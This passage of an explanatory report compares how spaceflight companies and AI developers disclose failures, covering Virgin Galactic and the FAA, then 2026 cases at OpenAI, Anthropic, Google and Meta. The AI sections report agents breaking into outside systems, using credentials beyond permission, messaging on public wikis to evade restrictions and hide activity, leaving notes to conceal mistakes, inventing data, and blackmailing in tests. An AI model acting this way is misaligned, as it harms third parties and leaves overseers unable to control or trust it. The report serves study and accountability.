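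The same law stopped the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from proposing most rules for the safety of people on board. This "learning period" was meant to end in 2012, but Congress has extended it several times, most recently in December 2024, and it now ends on 1 January 2028 (FAA, *Human Space Flight*). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025), the FAA may act sooner if a design or practice has killed or seriously injured someone on board, or contributed to an unplanned event that put them at high risk. Only a fatal crash in 2014 has met that test, and the FAA made no new rules in response.

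The FAA still licenses launches to protect people on the ground and in other aircraft, and the law also requires it to promote the industry. When a launch goes wrong, the company normally investigates itself. In *Commercial Space Transportation* (2023), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 50 mishaps in 433 launches between 2000 and January 2023. The FAA had authority over the investigations of 49 and let the company lead every one. FAA staff join the company's meetings, can direct it to look further, and approve its final report. FAA staff told GAO that companies know their own rockets best and that investigations by the agency would take 10 to 20 times as long.

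GAO read 40 of these company reports, all from before a 2021 rule that required companies to look for the root cause. Some identified only the technical fault. One listed a structural failure as the cause without explaining why the structure had failed. The FAA hired the Aerospace Corporation, a research centre, to review several investigations, and its reviewers found wider problems, such as weaknesses in how one company developed its rockets. The FAA doesn't plan to publish those reviews because they may contain business secrets or export-controlled information.

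The public usually gets much less information. A year after a Blue Origin rocket failed in September 2022, the FAA (2023) issued a short notice saying that an engine nozzle had overheated and broken. The FAA required Blue Origin to make 21 changes but described only a few of them.

A company may submit a narrow report without meaning to hide anything. FAA officials said they had asked the Aerospace Corporation for a broader analysis than they expected from companies. They also said they had never seen a company wilfully hide a violation, but they would not have seen any attempt that succeeded.

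### Deaths in the Mojave Desert

In July 2007, a tank of nitrous oxide exploded during a rocket test in Mojave, California, killing three workers and injuring three others, according to Giant Freakin Robot's *Virgin Galactic Explosion Caused By Pilot Error*. Their employer, Scaled Composites, was developing SpaceShipTwo for Virgin Galactic. California's workplace-safety regulator later fined Scaled for failing to train its workers properly about the gas.

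On 31 October 2014, the first SpaceShipTwo broke up on a test flight, killing the co-pilot and seriously injuring the pilot. The ship had a hinged tail, called the feather, which tilted up to slow its fall back to Earth. The Space Review explains that the co-pilot unlocked the feather about 15 seconds too early. The air then forced the tail up while the rocket was still firing, and the ship broke apart.

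Scaled could not have hidden either accident, but outsiders did not know what its staff had known beforehand. The National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash independently and presented its findings at a public meeting in July 2015. SpaceNews reported that Scaled's engineers and pilots knew, at least informally, that unlocking the feather early would be catastrophic. The company had never formally considered that a pilot might do it. Board member Robert Sumwalt said Scaled had relied entirely on its pilots making no mistake, and asked why it had accepted a risk from a person that would be unacceptable in a machine.

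The FAA required companies to consider human error in their hazard analyses but waived the requirement for Scaled, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The board also found that FAA staff had felt pressure to move applications along, though CBS News noted that the board did not say what kind of pressure or why.

Scaled's staff knew about the danger and do not seem to have concealed it, but nobody wrote it down, so the FAA had no document to ask about. The public learned of this gap only because a man died and an outside agency investigated. If the co-pilot had unlocked the feather early and the ship had survived, Scaled would probably have led the investigation itself.

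### The damaged tail in 2019

Virgin Galactic's next ship, *Unity*, reached the edge of space on 22 February 2019 with two pilots and an employee on board. It landed safely, but staff then found a long gash in a horizontal stabiliser, a part of the tail that keeps the ship from pitching up or down. Todd Ericson, the company's head of safety, later told the journalist Nicholas Schmidle, "I don't know how we didn't lose the vehicle and kill three people."

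Shareholders quote this remark in the *Plaintiffs' Fourth Amended Complaint* (2025), which accuses the company of misleading them. The complaint draws on Schmidle's 2021 book, *Test Gods*, as well as a blogger's anonymous source and former employees. No trial has tested its claims. But Ericson spoke to Schmidle on the record, and the company's president, Mike Moses, did not deny the damage. Moses told *The Washington Post* that the company had immediately informed its board, its shareholders and the FAA.

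The company did not tell its prospective shareholders about the damage. Ericson resigned in June 2019 after losing confidence in how the company handled safety. In July the company announced a merger that would put its shares on the stock market, and said that two crewed spaceflights had demonstrated "the repeatability of the full flight profile". *Unity* was grounded at the time, awaiting new stabilisers, and did not fly on its own again until May 2020. The public learned of the damage on 1 February 2021, almost two years after the flight, when the *Post* reported what was in Schmidle's book.

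According to the complaint, Schmidle wrote that the company kept the damage quiet because it might frighten investors before the share listing. This private incentive to conceal is much like the one Sarepta had on the day it announced its job cuts. The shareholders say that Virgin Galactic later raised more than $1.3 billion and that its founder, Richard Branson, sold a similar amount of his own shares.

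The legal cost was small by comparison. The *Preliminary Approval Order* (2026) shows that a judge let the claims about the hidden damage go forward against Branson and the company. According to Kessler Topaz's *Virgin Galactic Holdings, Inc. Securities Fraud Class Action*, Virgin Galactic then agreed to pay $8.5 million, less than 1% of what it had raised, and the court gave preliminary approval in March 2026. Virgin Galactic (2026) announced that a related case, brought by shareholders on the company's behalf, ended that August with a $2.75 million payment to the company and no finding of wrongdoing. Companies settle weak cases as well as strong ones, so the sums don't show whether the shareholders were right. They do suggest that the risk of a lawsuit would have given a manager little reason to forgo a share listing.

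### Outside the permitted airspace

On 11 July 2021, Branson and five employees flew to the edge of space on *Unity* while much of the world's press watched. On the way down, the ship spent 1 minute and 41 seconds outside the airspace the FAA had assigned to it. The press didn't notice at the time, but Schmidle revealed it in *The New Yorker* on 1 September, along with cockpit alarms about the ship's path.

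SpacePolicyOnline's *FAA To Virgin Galactic* (2021) describes the disagreement that followed. Schmidle reported that the ship's path had been too shallow, which could have endangered everyone on board. The company replied that high winds had changed the path, the pilots had responded as trained, and nobody had been in danger. It also said that FAA representatives were in the control room during the flight and attended the discussions afterwards.

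If so, the regulator had a chance to learn of the deviation that day. Virgin Galactic (2021) dates the start of the FAA's inquiry to 11 August, three weeks before the public heard about it. Branson sold about $300 million of shares that month, according to the shareholders' complaint.

On 2 September, a few hours after Virgin Galactic announced its next flight, the FAA barred *Unity* from flying. It lifted the ban on 29 September. In its closing statement, which appears in SpacePolicyOnline's *FAA Completes Investigation, Virgin Galactic Cleared to Fly* (2021), the FAA said the company had "failed to communicate the deviation to the FAA as required". Virgin Galactic agreed to reserve more airspace and to notify air traffic controllers of events in real time.

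The inquiry did not settle whether the people on board had been in danger, which is what a future passenger would most want to know. Fortune's *Virgin Galactic cannot go to space until investigation into July's historic flight* (2021) points out that crew safety was outside the FAA's jurisdiction. That left passengers with the company's account and a journalist's.

Both problems became public because Virgin Galactic had let Schmidle follow its test programme for several years and some of its staff, including lead test pilot Mark Stucky, trusted him. ThePrint reports that Stucky lost his flying duties after the book came out and that the company fired him about a week after Branson's flight. Even if the company had other reasons, colleagues could easily have taken his dismissal as a warning. A competitor that had never let a writer in would have had a better chance of keeping similar problems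 secret.

### What NASA made public

NASA pays private companies to fly its astronauts, so as a customer it can demand information that the FAA, as a regulator, doesn't seek. On 20 April 2019, SpaceX was preparing to fire the escape engines of its Crew Dragon capsule on a test stand in Florida when the capsule exploded. Nobody was hurt. People miles away could see the smoke, and a video of the explosion soon leaked, but SpaceX did not confirm that the capsule had been destroyed until a NASA press conference on 2 May.

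SpaceX investigated with NASA's help and explained the cause publicly in July. A leaking part had let liquid oxidiser, which makes fuel burn, into tubing that carried high-pressure helium. When the system was pressurised, the liquid slammed into a titanium valve and ignited it. GAO describes an unnamed launch company that found a dangerous reaction between an oxidiser and titanium, studied it with NASA, and published a warning with specifications for the whole industry. The details match the Crew Dragon explosion. The warning gave competitors useful information about a hazard unrelated to SpaceX's business secrets.

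NASA was slower to reveal a failure that outsiders had not seen. In December 2019, a clock error kept Boeing's uncrewed Starliner capsule from reaching the International Space Station. While the capsule was in orbit, Boeing found and fixed a second software error, which could have made a discarded section of the spacecraft hit the capsule. The public learned of the second error in February 2020, when NASA's independent safety panel discussed it at an open meeting. A review of the flight produced 80 recommendations, but NASA published only a summary because the full list contained Boeing's confidential information.

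Other regulators can face the same limit. NASA investigated two mishaps on FAA-licensed flights and in both cases found broader causes than the companies had. FAA officials told GAO that they receive only NASA's public summaries, which are of little use to them without the test data. NASA also relies on these companies to carry its astronauts, so it has its own reasons to want the public to trust them.

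### Did companies fear for the industry?

The research organisation RAND assessed the industry for Congress in 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service, RAND argued that a prominent accident could drive customers away from every company and lead Congress or regulators to impose new rules. If companies believed this, they would share an incentive to conceal failures.

The exception to the learning period could strengthen that incentive. A company that reports a frightening near miss may give the FAA legal grounds to write a rule that also binds its competitors. If Ericson was right about the 2019 flight, it might have qualified for the exception. But Virgin Galactic says it told the FAA about the damage, and no rule followed. Schmidle's account, as the shareholders relay it, gives no sign that managers were worried about investors in any company but their own.

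Companies have argued against early regulation. A senior SpaceX executive warned that premature rules for the safety of people on board could "risk freezing the industry at an early stage". The operators on the FAA's advisory committee unanimously supported the learning period, and the committee wrote that the industry might not be ready for regulation for decades. *Extend the Learning Period and Preserve Informed Consent*, from the advocacy group Alliance for Space Development, asked for at least eight more years. All of them openly opposed rules, which is different from arguing that companies should keep failures quiet.

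In 2010, the FAA tried to set up a voluntary system for sharing lessons from mishaps, but the companies chose not to take part. GAO later asked companies and officials about the obstacles to sharing.

| Objection to sharing lessons | Who would bear the harm |
|---|---|
| Competitors could learn business secrets | The company that reports |
| A report could lead to penalties, bad publicity or lost sales | The company that reports |
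| A report could attract regulators' attention | The company that reports, and possibly its competitors |
| Foreign powers could learn about military technology | The country |
| Rockets differ too much for the lessons to transfer | Nobody, but sharing would be less useful |

Of the reasons for not reporting that came up in GAO's interviews, only fear of regulators' attention could plausibly reflect an incentive shared across the industry, but GAO lists it among the consequences for the company that reports. The interviews can't rule out a desire to protect the industry's image, because people may be reluctant to admit that to a government auditor.

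The companies' treatment of one another suggests that they did not see their fortunes as closely linked. Two days before Branson's flight, Blue Origin publicly pointed out that its rocket had an escape system and Virgin Galactic's did not. The FAA's ban that September applied only to Virgin Galactic, and SpaceX sent four private passengers into orbit on 15 September while *Unity* was still grounded. A passenger's death might affect the other companies far more, but as of May 2025 no passenger had died on an American commercial spaceflight.

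### What the learning period produced

Supporters of the learning period, a ban on new rules, say that companies will build up shared safety knowledge, agree on voluntary standards, and then be ready for regulation. When the ban had been in place for almost two decades, RAND did not find that it had itself helped to produce standards or readiness for regulation. The FAA's advisory committee, which wanted the ban to continue, described companies' use of published safety standards as "minimal".

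In 2015, after the SpaceShipTwo crash, the safety board recommended a database of lessons from mishaps. The FAA began consulting companies about a formal system for sharing these lessons in May 2023, but none existed when GAO reported that December. FAA inspectors did pass on advice from one company to another without naming the source, and companies exchanged some information at meetings on technical standards.

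Secrecy is only part of the explanation. By May 2025 the industry had made 51 licensed or permitted flights with people on board, more than half of them since 2021, so there was little to learn from for most of the learning period. The vehicles also differ greatly, so capsule makers would learn little about their own designs from a fault in *Unity*'s tail. They might still learn something from how Virgin Galactic's managers responded to Ericson.

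Federal law shields safety information that airlines volunteer, but as of May 2025 no such law specifically covered spaceflight companies, which had to rely on general exemptions for trade secrets. Removing a company's name from a report would offer little protection, because only three American companies could launch people into space and competitors could often guess which one had written it.

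## What have AI developers disclosed late or not at all?

Several failures by AI developers became public in 2026 because the developers' software had left traces on other people's websites, whereas Virgin Galactic's problems became public because the company had let a journalist watch its test flights. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to work through a task in many steps, with tools such as a web browser and without a person approving each step. Developers try out agents in a test environment, a set of computers meant to limit what the agents can reach so that their mistakes do no harm outside it.

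In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all admitted that their models had entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI has the most known cases, perhaps partly because outsiders have searched hardest for its agents. Dates below are in 2026 unless marked otherwise.

| What happened | When the company knew | When it told victims or authorities | When the public learned | Who made it public |
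|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 19–20 July, after earlier warning signs | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI's agents used a German wiki to exchange messages, May–June | OpenAI has not said; possibly June | The EU by 7 September; the wiki's host had heard nothing by 9 September | 4 September | Outside researchers and Reuters |
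| An OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal, 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September | Australia's prime minister |
| OpenAI's models hid mistakes, invented data or shared files without permission, from October 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | 16 September | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations, from April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
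| Google's Gemini broke into three companies, May | Late July at the latest | Unknown | 18 September | *The Wall Street Journal* |
| Meta's models broke into outside systems during tests | Unknown | Unknown | By 26 August | Meta |
| Agents tried to break into a university library, a data company and an Australian health agency, May–June | Unknown | Unknown | 23 September | Transluce, a research group |
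| Agents edited Wikimedia's sites and burdened its servers | Unknown | Wikimedia found out for itself | 5 October | Wikimedia |

### Warning signs before the Hugging Face breach

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that autonomous AI agents had attacked it, as the software developer Willison recounts. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July. The next day, it connected this activity to the attack. It told Hugging Face, and it made its role public on 21 July. That was quick, but Hugging Face was already investigating, so OpenAI probably couldn't have kept its role secret for long.

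The same report describes warnings that OpenAI missed. In late May, a team inside the company saw agents leaving messages for one another in an internal software store and reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the message board and to a hacking test, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the store. OpenAI took it offline and told the software's maker about the flaw. It restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

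OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board at that point or see why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some of the signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Some employees had the facts, but nobody seems to have put them together, much as Scaled Composites' engineers knew informally about a danger that the company never formally considered. If OpenAI's account is accurate, it overlooked the danger rather than hiding it.

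OpenAI first publicly described the events of May at a security conference in Las Vegas in early August, Fortune (2026) reported. The technical report followed three weeks later and left out another group of agents that had been exchanging messages on a public website that spring.

### The German wiki

On 4 September, Reuters published *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, an investigation by Seetharaman and Satter. Researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anybody can edit. The agents were sharing ways to cheat on their tasks, get round OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. When the site's moderator began deleting their pages in June, the agents made backups.

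The tasks themselves appear to have been harmless. The researchers think OpenAI had asked the agents difficult research questions and allowed them to read the web but not post on it. About half of the agents used names that suggested a link with OpenAI, and much of the traffic came from a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. After publication, OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own.

OpenAI did not say when it had found out about the wiki incident. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and had kept the incident quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Someone at OpenAI may have known much earlier. The timeline in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), shows internet addresses belonging to OpenAI in the wiki's records on 21 and 22 June, just before the agents stopped posting. If OpenAI's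 staff were investigating the agents, somebody at the company knew before the Hugging Face breach and more than ten weeks before the public did. But the addresses don't show who visited, what they understood or whether they told anyone senior.

Four people also told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more widely at this kind of activity but had met resistance from others in the company, including legal advisers. OpenAI responded: "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false." The denial covers only the legal team, leaving open whether other people resisted a wider investigation and who decided not to publish.

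Fortune's Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* that executives had pressured employees to keep quiet. This is a different and stronger accusation than the one from Reuters, which had described resistance to widening an investigation. Managers might resist because they fear what investigators will find, or because the same people are needed for a bigger emergency. The sources were unnamed, so outsiders can't judge how much they saw or whether they had a grievance. But they agree with OpenAI on the main point, since OpenAI has never claimed that it first learned of the wiki from Reuters.

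OpenAI gave several reasons for its silence about the wiki. One, which it gave Reuters before publication, was that the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so would not have belonged in a report on that breach. But the technical report included an episode from 26 May, even though OpenAI said it had no evidence linking that episode to the breach. The episode involved Hugging Face accounts, which gave OpenAI another reason to include it. Even so, the report traced agents' message boards back to May, so it would have been a natural place to mention the wiki.

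After publication, OpenAI called the wiki a case of misalignment, in which an AI system fails to follow human intentions, and said it resembled cases the company had already disclosed. It added that the industry had no standard for disclosing such behaviour. Nolan reports that no American law required disclosure, and the EU code OpenAI had signed set no deadline for this kind of event, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

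The lack of a standard helps explain why OpenAI didn't publish, but it is a poor reason for not contacting the people who ran the wiki. In July, without an AI standard, OpenAI told a software maker about a flaw within a day of finding the damage and warned Hugging Face just as quickly. The moderator had spent hours cleaning up, and Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, said OpenAI had not been in touch.

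Leitner's comments appeared in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, which Satter and Seetharaman published on 9 September. By then, six groups of investigators had traced the agents to other sites, including a chemistry wiki set up by a schoolteacher. One researcher counted 18 new sites and Von Arx's group counted 23, though Reuters could not check every claim. The reporters described the messages as closer to spam than to hacking. OpenAI may sincerely have thought them too minor to announce, especially compared with the Hugging Face breach.

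What OpenAI told politicians is harder to explain. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to ask the company whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says it refused to answer. Mowshowitz says OpenAI did reply, on 31 August, but left out the wiki even though one of the questions covered it, and he calls this a cover-up. The difference matters because someone who is refused an answer at least knows that something is missing.

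The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it a report on the wiki, but would not say when. If the report arrived before 4 September, OpenAI had told a regulator but not the public, as Sarepta did with its third patient's death. If it arrived later, the press coverage may have prompted it.

Von Arx doubts that the Hugging Face breach would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki first. That assumes OpenAI understood the wiki by late June and that publicity would have made it stop testing. Publicity might have stopped the testing, but OpenAI had already continued despite internal warnings about agents passing messages and reaching the internet.

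### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI told Reuters for the article of 9 September that a wider review had "not identified other activity matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face". The company had known for about four weeks that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website. It emailed the Australian government about this at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, when it was still 9 September in the United States. The statement to Reuters may have been accurate, since the Australian case was smaller, but readers could not have told from it that the case existed.

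Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline of the breach, based on almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government released in November. An agent researching medical spending had failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, it broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

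OpenAI's email came 83 days after the break-in. The company may not have known about the break-in for up to 54 of those days, because it found the case by searching back through billions of training and test runs. It had recorded the case internally by 12 August, so it knew for at least the last 29 days without telling Australia.

During those 29 days the portal still had the weakness that the agent had exploited, and its owner did not know to fix it. OpenAI may have needed some of the time to confirm what the agent had done. The released documents, as Information Age describes them, give no reason for the delay.

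The public didn't learn of the breach for another two weeks, and Australia was responsible for much of that delay. OpenAI had written to an address meant for the public to report security flaws. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, didn't notice the email until the next afternoon, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to. OpenAI had offered a briefing in its first email, but the technical briefing didn't happen until 22 September.

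Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach the next day in New York, after speaking to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He complained that the company had taken "way too long" and had notified Australia in an unacceptable way, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). An inquiry was to consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. OpenAI replied that "our models took actions we did not intend." The article dates the break-in to 18 July, but it probably means 18 June, because the released documents give 19 June, which was still 18 June in the United States.

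A Canadian town had made a similar complaint earlier in the year. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allegedly killed eight people, six of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the suspect's account the previous June after its systems flagged it, but had not told the police. Altman apologised to the town in a letter in April (Fortune, 2026).

Here OpenAI failed to pass on a warning about a customer, and it would have had to weigh the customer's privacy. The Next Web (2026) says OpenAI has since lowered its threshold for reporting threats, which suggests it hadn't judged the account dangerous enough to report under the old one.

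### Failures that only OpenAI could see

The wiki and the Medicare portal belonged to other people, who could have noticed the agents themselves. Much of what goes wrong when a company trains an AI model happens on its own computers, where nobody outside can look. On 16 September, OpenAI published six incidents, several of them of this kind. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, and Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, describe them:

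- An unreleased model wrote notes telling itself to disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 such notes.
- During training, the model GPT-5.6 Sol left itself instructions to conceal mistakes. One read: "Be transparent only if asked."
- A model used login details that it had found online without permission. When it still could not find the earnings figures it wanted, it made them up.
- Models uploaded files to public websites without asking the user, in one case to create a source they could cite.
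- Agents in separate training runs exchanged requests and answers through the internal software store.
- Agents told to use only local files put a workbook on public websites so that other agents could read it.

The first two are the best evidence of candour in OpenAI's record. The notes existed only in its own files, so they probably wouldn't have come out unless an employee talked. They also make the company's newest models look untrustworthy, which can't have helped sales. But OpenAI published them 12 days after the wiki story, when it was under pressure to be open, and one of the six resembled the message board it had described in August.

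The earliest incident dates from October 2025, 11 months before publication. The accounts don't establish when OpenAI discovered each incident, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap was delay in finding the behaviour and how much in reporting it. OpenAI conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". It blamed the lack of a systematic approach and announced a voluntary process with a timetable for future cases.

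The six did not include the Medicare break-in, which was worse than any of them. OpenAI had told Services Australia by then, but the agency's staff had confirmed the weakness only the day before, and publishing immediately could have drawn attackers to the portal. If OpenAI had told the agency in August, the repair could already have been finished.

In July, before the wiki story, OpenAI voluntarily disclosed that an internal model had behaved badly enough for the company to take it offline and build new safeguards. Mowshowitz, one of the company's harshest critics over the wiki, praised the disclosure as candid. OpenAI kept it off its official account because it worried that people would see it as "self-promotional hype". Reports that a model is dangerously capable can make it sound impressive, so an AI developer may lose less by disclosing some failures than a carmaker or drug company would.

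### One testing firm, different dates

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, worked for several of the largest developers. In its exercises, a model had to break into a made-up company and retrieve a piece of information. A mistake in the setup gave the models internet access they were not meant to have, and some of them attacked real organisations. The developers therefore learned of similar failures with the same cause in the same month, but they made them public at different times.

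Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. It began the review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests that day. By the next day it had searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April. It contacted Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed a break-in, and it was still trying to reach the third.

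Google took much longer to disclose its case. On 18 September, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Google's AI model, Gemini, had broken into three companies in May. *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google confirmed this the same day. Irregular says it told all the developers concerned in late July. If so, Google knew for about seven weeks before it said anything publicly.

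The seriousness of the incidents doesn't explain the difference, because Anthropic published seven weeks earlier even though, judging by what the models did, it had more to be embarrassed about. Gemini stopped as soon as it recognised that it had reached real companies. One of Anthropic's models carried on after recognising this and got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data. Another published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. Only the newest of the three Anthropic models involved stopped of its own accord.

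Security doesn't fully explain Google's silence either. On 18 September, Irregular said it had fixed every known problem on its side weeks earlier, so publication in early September would not have exposed an unfixed fault in its tests. The affected companies may have needed time to repair their own systems or asked Google not to name them, but Anthropic had published without naming its victims.

Google says its staff contacted the companies, but Sabin gives no date. If Google told them in July, only the public was left waiting, but if it told them in September, they spent weeks unaware of their weak passwords or exposed login details. Google may not have known about the break-ins until Irregular told it, which would explain the delay from May to late July, just as Anthropic's failure to notice explains the delay from April to July.

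Meta's timing fell somewhere between the two. Axios reported on 26 August that Meta and Anthropic had both said, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, that their models had broken into real systems during testing. Sabin groups Meta's and OpenAI's cases with those at Irregular, but does not say when either company found out.

Disclosing early let Anthropic describe the incidents in its own terms. It said that it had found them by looking for them, that its models had not needed to break out of a sealed environment, and that it considered the failures closer to an operational mistake than to misalignment. Those claims may be right, but outsiders had little to check them against at first, because Anthropic planned to release only one edited transcript in the following week. It was also arranging an independent review with access to all the transcripts.

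Anthropic named three models in its July post but counted four in its later share prospectus. It took about two months to notice its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police. The company generally disclosed failures within days of learning about them, but it could go months without noticing one.

### What Transluce found that no company had disclosed

Transluce, a non-profit that studies the behaviour of AI systems, searched the public records of web services that agents had used to fetch pages. On 23 September, its report *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) described three attempted break-ins that no company had made public. The targets were the University of New Mexico's digital library, the data company Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The attempts took place in May and June, apparently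 while agents were looking up ordinary facts, and none seems to have succeeded.

Cable and colleagues link the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to the agents that had used the German wiki, because the targets, methods and timing match. They do not make the same direct link for the university library. Fortune's Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, instead links the Data USA and institute attempts to the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a different group from the one Transluce identified.

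The researchers also found similar activity from 6 March, about two months before the earliest warning sign that OpenAI had described. Weaker evidence goes back to November 2025. The records continue until at least 16 September, four weeks after OpenAI announced stricter controls on its agents. If those later agents were OpenAI's, the controls had not fully worked, but the agents could have belonged to someone else, since anyone can use the services.

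A week later, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) reported two more failed attempts in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*. On 17 June, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website, including a crude attempt to get past its filters. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai". The agents seem to have been answering a question from a test Google had published for anyone to use, so the question alone doesn't identify the developer, though the tag points towards OpenAI. Transluce told the department about the requests on 25 September, and a spokesperson said its services had not suffered.

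The other target was Library and Archives Canada, where 13 of 899 requests for old divorce records contained attempted attacks. Transluce did not confidently attribute these to OpenAI. It also found agents aggressively using sites belonging to the White House, several federal departments and five states, but found no case in which they obtained non-public information.

Other investigators found more activity by OpenAI's agents. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the security company Asymmetric listed 55 sites from which the agents had collected data between March and 20 September, including the FBI's crime statistics site. Most of the data was public. On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and sent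 its servers millions of requests. *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026), a blog post by an AI consultant, stresses that Wikimedia discovered this itself.

OpenAI may not have known about many of these cases. A review that could find one break-in among billions of runs might have found others, but a few failed attempts on a library website would be easy to miss or dismiss. After May, OpenAI had good reason to look for more cases, but counting every new discovery as something it hid would probably overstate how much it concealed.

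The behaviour extends beyond OpenAI. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists an October post about agents, running on the models MiniMax, GLM and Grok, that tried to get round a government website's registration and bot checks. Transluce did not establish that any of them succeeded. Someone other than the developers may have been running the agents, in which case the developers might have had nothing to disclose. For two other October findings, Transluce could identify neither the model nor the operator.

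Searches of this kind reveal only what agents did through services that keep public records. Transluce's report of 23 September described the failed attempts on the Australian health institute but missed the successful break-in at the Medicare portal at about the same time. Albanese announced that break-in the day the report came out.

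## Are AI developers protecting the industry or only themselves?

OpenAI learned that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website at least 29 days before it told Australia. It may have feared harm to its own business or a backlash against AI as a whole. As with Arden's robots, silence alone can't reveal the motive, but other behaviour might.

| Behaviour | If the shared incentive dominates | If the private incentive dominates |
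|---|---|---|
| A rival's failure | Developers keep quiet about it | Developers point it out when they would gain by doing so |
| A developer's own failure | It hides what would alarm people about AI in general | It hides what would cost it money, customers or a lawsuit |
| Reporting rules | Developers press together for narrow rules | Each presses for rules that spare it or burden its rivals |
| Arguments for secrecy | Damage to AI's future | Trade secrets, legal risk and cost |

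These predictions are rough. A developer may say nothing about a rival's failure because it hasn't heard of it. If cover-ups cause most of the damage, an industry can also have a selfish reason to favour disclosure. An appeal to the industry's reputation is therefore evidence of a shared incentive to conceal failures only when someone uses it to argue for disclosing less.

### What developers say about one another

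In June 2025, Anthropic published tests of 16 models from several developers. The tests placed each model in a fictional company and revealed that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Many models tried to blackmail him. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 and a Google model did so in 96% of trials, and models from OpenAI and xAI did so in 80%. Two months later, Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of running their safety tests on each other's models. Anthropic reported that two of OpenAI's models helped with simulated misuse more readily than its own did.

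Some employees have been blunter. When xAI released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, Boaz Barak of OpenAI called the company's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch "reckless".

An industry whose members were protecting one another would not behave like this, but these critics exposed weaknesses in models that anyone could test, or an omission that anyone could see. A developer's response to learning of a rival's hidden failure would reveal more. No competing developer made any of the known 2026 incidents public, but there is also no evidence that a competitor knew about them beforehand. Irregular, the testing firm, did know about failures at several developers. It told the companies concerned, and the public heard from Anthropic and *The Wall Street Journal*. A contractor has its own reasons to keep its clients'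 secrets, so Irregular's discretion reveals little about the developers' motives.

### Lobbying over what to report

OpenAI's position on incident reporting changed during 2026. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) backed the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, but listed incident reporting among the "more ambitious ideas" that policymakers should begin to consider. By 9 September, after the Hugging Face breach and the story about the German wiki, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, had called for clear federal rules on reporting incidents. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) said OpenAI had changed its mind on some state bills because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. Embarrassment over the company's own failures may also have contributed.

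Lehane also described a rule that OpenAI had advocated in California. It would require a developer to give "prompt written notice to affected parties" if its model, during development or testing, bypassed another organisation's security controls without permission and materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information.

OpenAI's proposal for prompt notice would have covered the Hugging Face breach and probably the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal. It would probably not have covered the German wiki, because anybody could edit it and the agents had no security controls to bypass. It would also not cover failed break-ins or a model's notes to itself about concealing mistakes. The developer would have to tell the victims, but not the public. OpenAI published the proposal on the same day, by American time, that it finally emailed Australia.

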